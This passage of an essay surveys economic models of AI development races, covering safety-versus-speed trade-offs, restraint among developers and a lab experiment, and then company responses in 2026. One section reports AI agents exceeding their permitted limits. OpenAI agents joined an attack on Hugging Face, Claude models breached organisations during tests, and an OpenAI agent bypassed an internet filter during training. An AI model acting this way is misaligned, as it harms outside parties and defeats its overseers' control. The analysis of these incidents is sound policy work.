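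The calculation changes if the first advanced system settles everyone's fate, because only the winner's care would matter. The losers' shortcuts would do no harm, so ten careless developers would together create a risk of 1 per cent. More competitors would increase the danger only by making the winner more careless.

### Why the winner cuts corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how this could happen in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), the starting point for most later models. Each team in their race has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely,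 where e is **enmity**, or how much a team hates losing to a rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same set-up and suggests that companies might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if winning brings only a modest advantage.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level, s. Winning rather than losing is worth e × s to a team. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, a gain of d × e × s/μ. Lower safety reduces its payoff only when it wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is d/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(n × e), or at complete safety (s = 1) if that formula gives more than 1.

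In the model, μ is the weight of capability relative to risk-taking, and e is the enmity between teams. When both are 1, two teams create a 50 per cent risk of disaster, five create 80 per cent and ten create 90 per cent. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so its care rarely protects it. If e is halved, two teams take no risk, but ten still create an 80 per cent risk. Raising μ also makes the race safer, because a team then wins mostly through capability and gains less from being reckless.

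Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams can see one another's capabilities. A team that leads by D then chooses a safety level of only D/e, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. With two teams and μ and e at 1, the average lead is a third, so the average risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent. This result assumes that each team sets its safety level only once, whereas a real company can watch its rivals for years and change course.

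### When every developer adds to the danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are split among more companies, each spends a larger share on speed, and existential risk rises. (The lead author is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not the Bruce Bueno de Mesquita who co-wrote the 1982 model of selective proliferation.)

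In the model, once the number of companies passes a critical point, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dropping out would not protect them, as Wioletta Dziuda explained in a University of Chicago Harris School summary (2026). The model also complicates the idea of restricting computing power, because when there are only a few companies, each can use extra resources to improve safety as well as speed.

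Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race in which a catastrophe at any company destroys them all. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety and chooses how much of the rest to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to accumulate before the systems become most dangerous.

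A company will delay another month only if the delay removes enough danger. If three companies moved together under a common rule, a month's delay would be worthwhile once it cut the total hazard by 0.25 per cent, which is the cost of receiving profits a month later. A company deciding alone needs a cut of about 8.3 per cent. It bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which raises the required cut from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent, and it risks losing the commercial prize to a faster rival, which adds another 7.5 points. For N companies the required cut is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

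| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, one of which slows down alone | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | not given | 57% |
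| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rise from 53 to 81 per cent comes entirely from companies moving faster, because in these rows the total danger at any given speed does not depend on the number of companies. Gan also let each new company add its own danger. Companies could then slow down as their number grew, but the total risk still rose in every case up to five companies.

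None of these figures is a forecast. The 75 per cent starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan set the strength of the prize's pull to make three companies spend half their computing power on capability, so the model cannot show that the prize makes real companies race. The common rule maximises the companies' own profits and leaves out everyone else's losses.

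The number of companies also affects how rivals react when one of them slows slightly. In the Chicago model they should slow down too. In Gan's model they slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps regardless of who wins. This is always true with two companies, but the threshold rises to 3 times with three companies, 15 times with five and 80 times with ten. Below the threshold, the others speed up when one company slows down.

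Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition may also lead some companies to delay releasing a system so that they can learn from their rivals' mistakes. Companies are more likely to release too early when their systems use similar technology.

### Can developers hold one another back?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow AI development without a government's help. Each can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is danger only while the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does.

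If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the danger of racing is below that rate, permanent restraint between two level companies breaks down. A company that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. When the danger is above this second rate, a company does better by slowing even if its rival never does, so constant racing by both cannot last. Between the two rates, each company holds back if the other does and races if the other races. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two rates are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a much smaller danger is enough to support restraint.

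In the middle range, the companies can keep to a safe pace by each threatening to race permanently if the other speeds up. This is a kind of deterrence, with a renewed race in place of nuclear retaliation. It depends on each company seeing what the other is doing. If a company can hide a new model until it goes on sale, it can build a lead before the other notices, and beyond a certain delay the threat no longer works. Secrecy breaks restraint here, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* openness about capabilities made things worse. The results differ because these companies can respond to each other's moves.

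Restraint between two companies is a poor guide to restraint among ten. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), extends a related argument to larger groups. Suppose the danger has grown so great that a company would rather stop than be the only one still developing. If all but one have stopped, the last will stop too. The company before it can foresee this and stops first, and so on back through the whole group. But every company has to see immediately when another stops and be certain that they all reason this way. If a company is independently 95 per cent sure of this for each rival, it is only 63 per cent sure of it for all nine rivals in a group of ten.

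Even two companies race until disaster strikes if they trust each other too little. Quicker detection does not always help, because each company then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

### An experiment with people in pairs

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants, who each chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The chance grew with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further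 round.

The researchers' two preregistered predictions failed. People chose the unsafe option about as often with a ceiling of 90 per cent as with one of 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen it.

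The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those ahead slightly more likely to repeat it. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment tested competitive pressure, not a shared danger.

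### What the companies did in 2026

Heads of leading AI companies have described their position in a way that roughly fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get, Fudenberg and Koh report.

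The next month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition makes sense if a company expects a rival to run the same risk anyway, but not if it fears only its own system.

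Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work later in the year, without waiting for anyone else. In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay within a test of hacking skills took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported a similar failure at Anthropic. The company then suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

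On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a planned model that, in tests, had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

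Eight days before OpenAI's September incident, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation, and immediately committed Anthropic to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Hassabis and Elon Musk also expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down.

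Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). In August he had called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this remark and also President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

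On 29 September Meta joined Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six signatories, all American, each agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, which may be why a company that opposed a slowdown could sign it.

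Gan applied his model to the accord and concluded that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before from going faster. If the audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, but the companies would offset part of the benefit by putting more into capability. If a common rule set the same share for safety, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

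### Survival, liability, regulators or reputation

Fear for survival explains what company leaders say about a joint pause better than it explains the pauses that took place. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, and it falls behind its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone anyway. Their agents had done something that outsiders could trace to a particular company. Another incident would hurt mainly that company rather than everyone, which gives it a reason to be careful even if its competitors are not.

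We can't easily tell which private cost mattered most. OpenAI could expect lawsuits, lost customers and hostile politicians after the Hugging Face attack. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection and competition agency, had begun investigating the industry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Reputation can explain the shelved model even without legal risk, since few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions. More simply, engineers may have had to stop to repair controls that did not work. But a failure of control is also evidence about larger dangers, so the incidents may have made the companies' leaders more afraid for everyone's survival.

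Unlike a shared danger, a private cost does not become a weaker deterrent as the number of developers grows. In the shortcut example, a fine of 1 for taking the shortcut, or an equal rise in its insurance premium, would be just enough to stop a developer, whether there were two developers or ten. The threat of a lawsuit after the catastrophe would add nothing, because the developer would already have lost everything and nobody would be left to sue. *The Suicide Region* (2025) similarly concludes that the race will stop only if developers themselves bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much private liability that would take.

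This remedy is weak because companies have to learn from small accidents about a disaster that may come without warning. Fines and lawsuits also restrain a developer only if it has something to lose. A new company with little money or reputation might accept a risk that would worry OpenAI, and courts in one country have little power over developers in another. As the number of developers grows, more of them are likely to have little to lose or to be outside the reach of a given country's courts.

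The companies' calls for regulation can also be read in more than one way. Some critics say that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front. The University of Chicago economists offer a less cynical explanation, that companies want common rules so they can be careful without losing ground. A company could have both motives. Accepting a limit on its own speed that outsiders could check would be better evidence of restraint than asking for rules, but none of the commitments the companies made in September 2026 includes such a limit. However, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, which could make it harder to hide a new AI model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress sooner.
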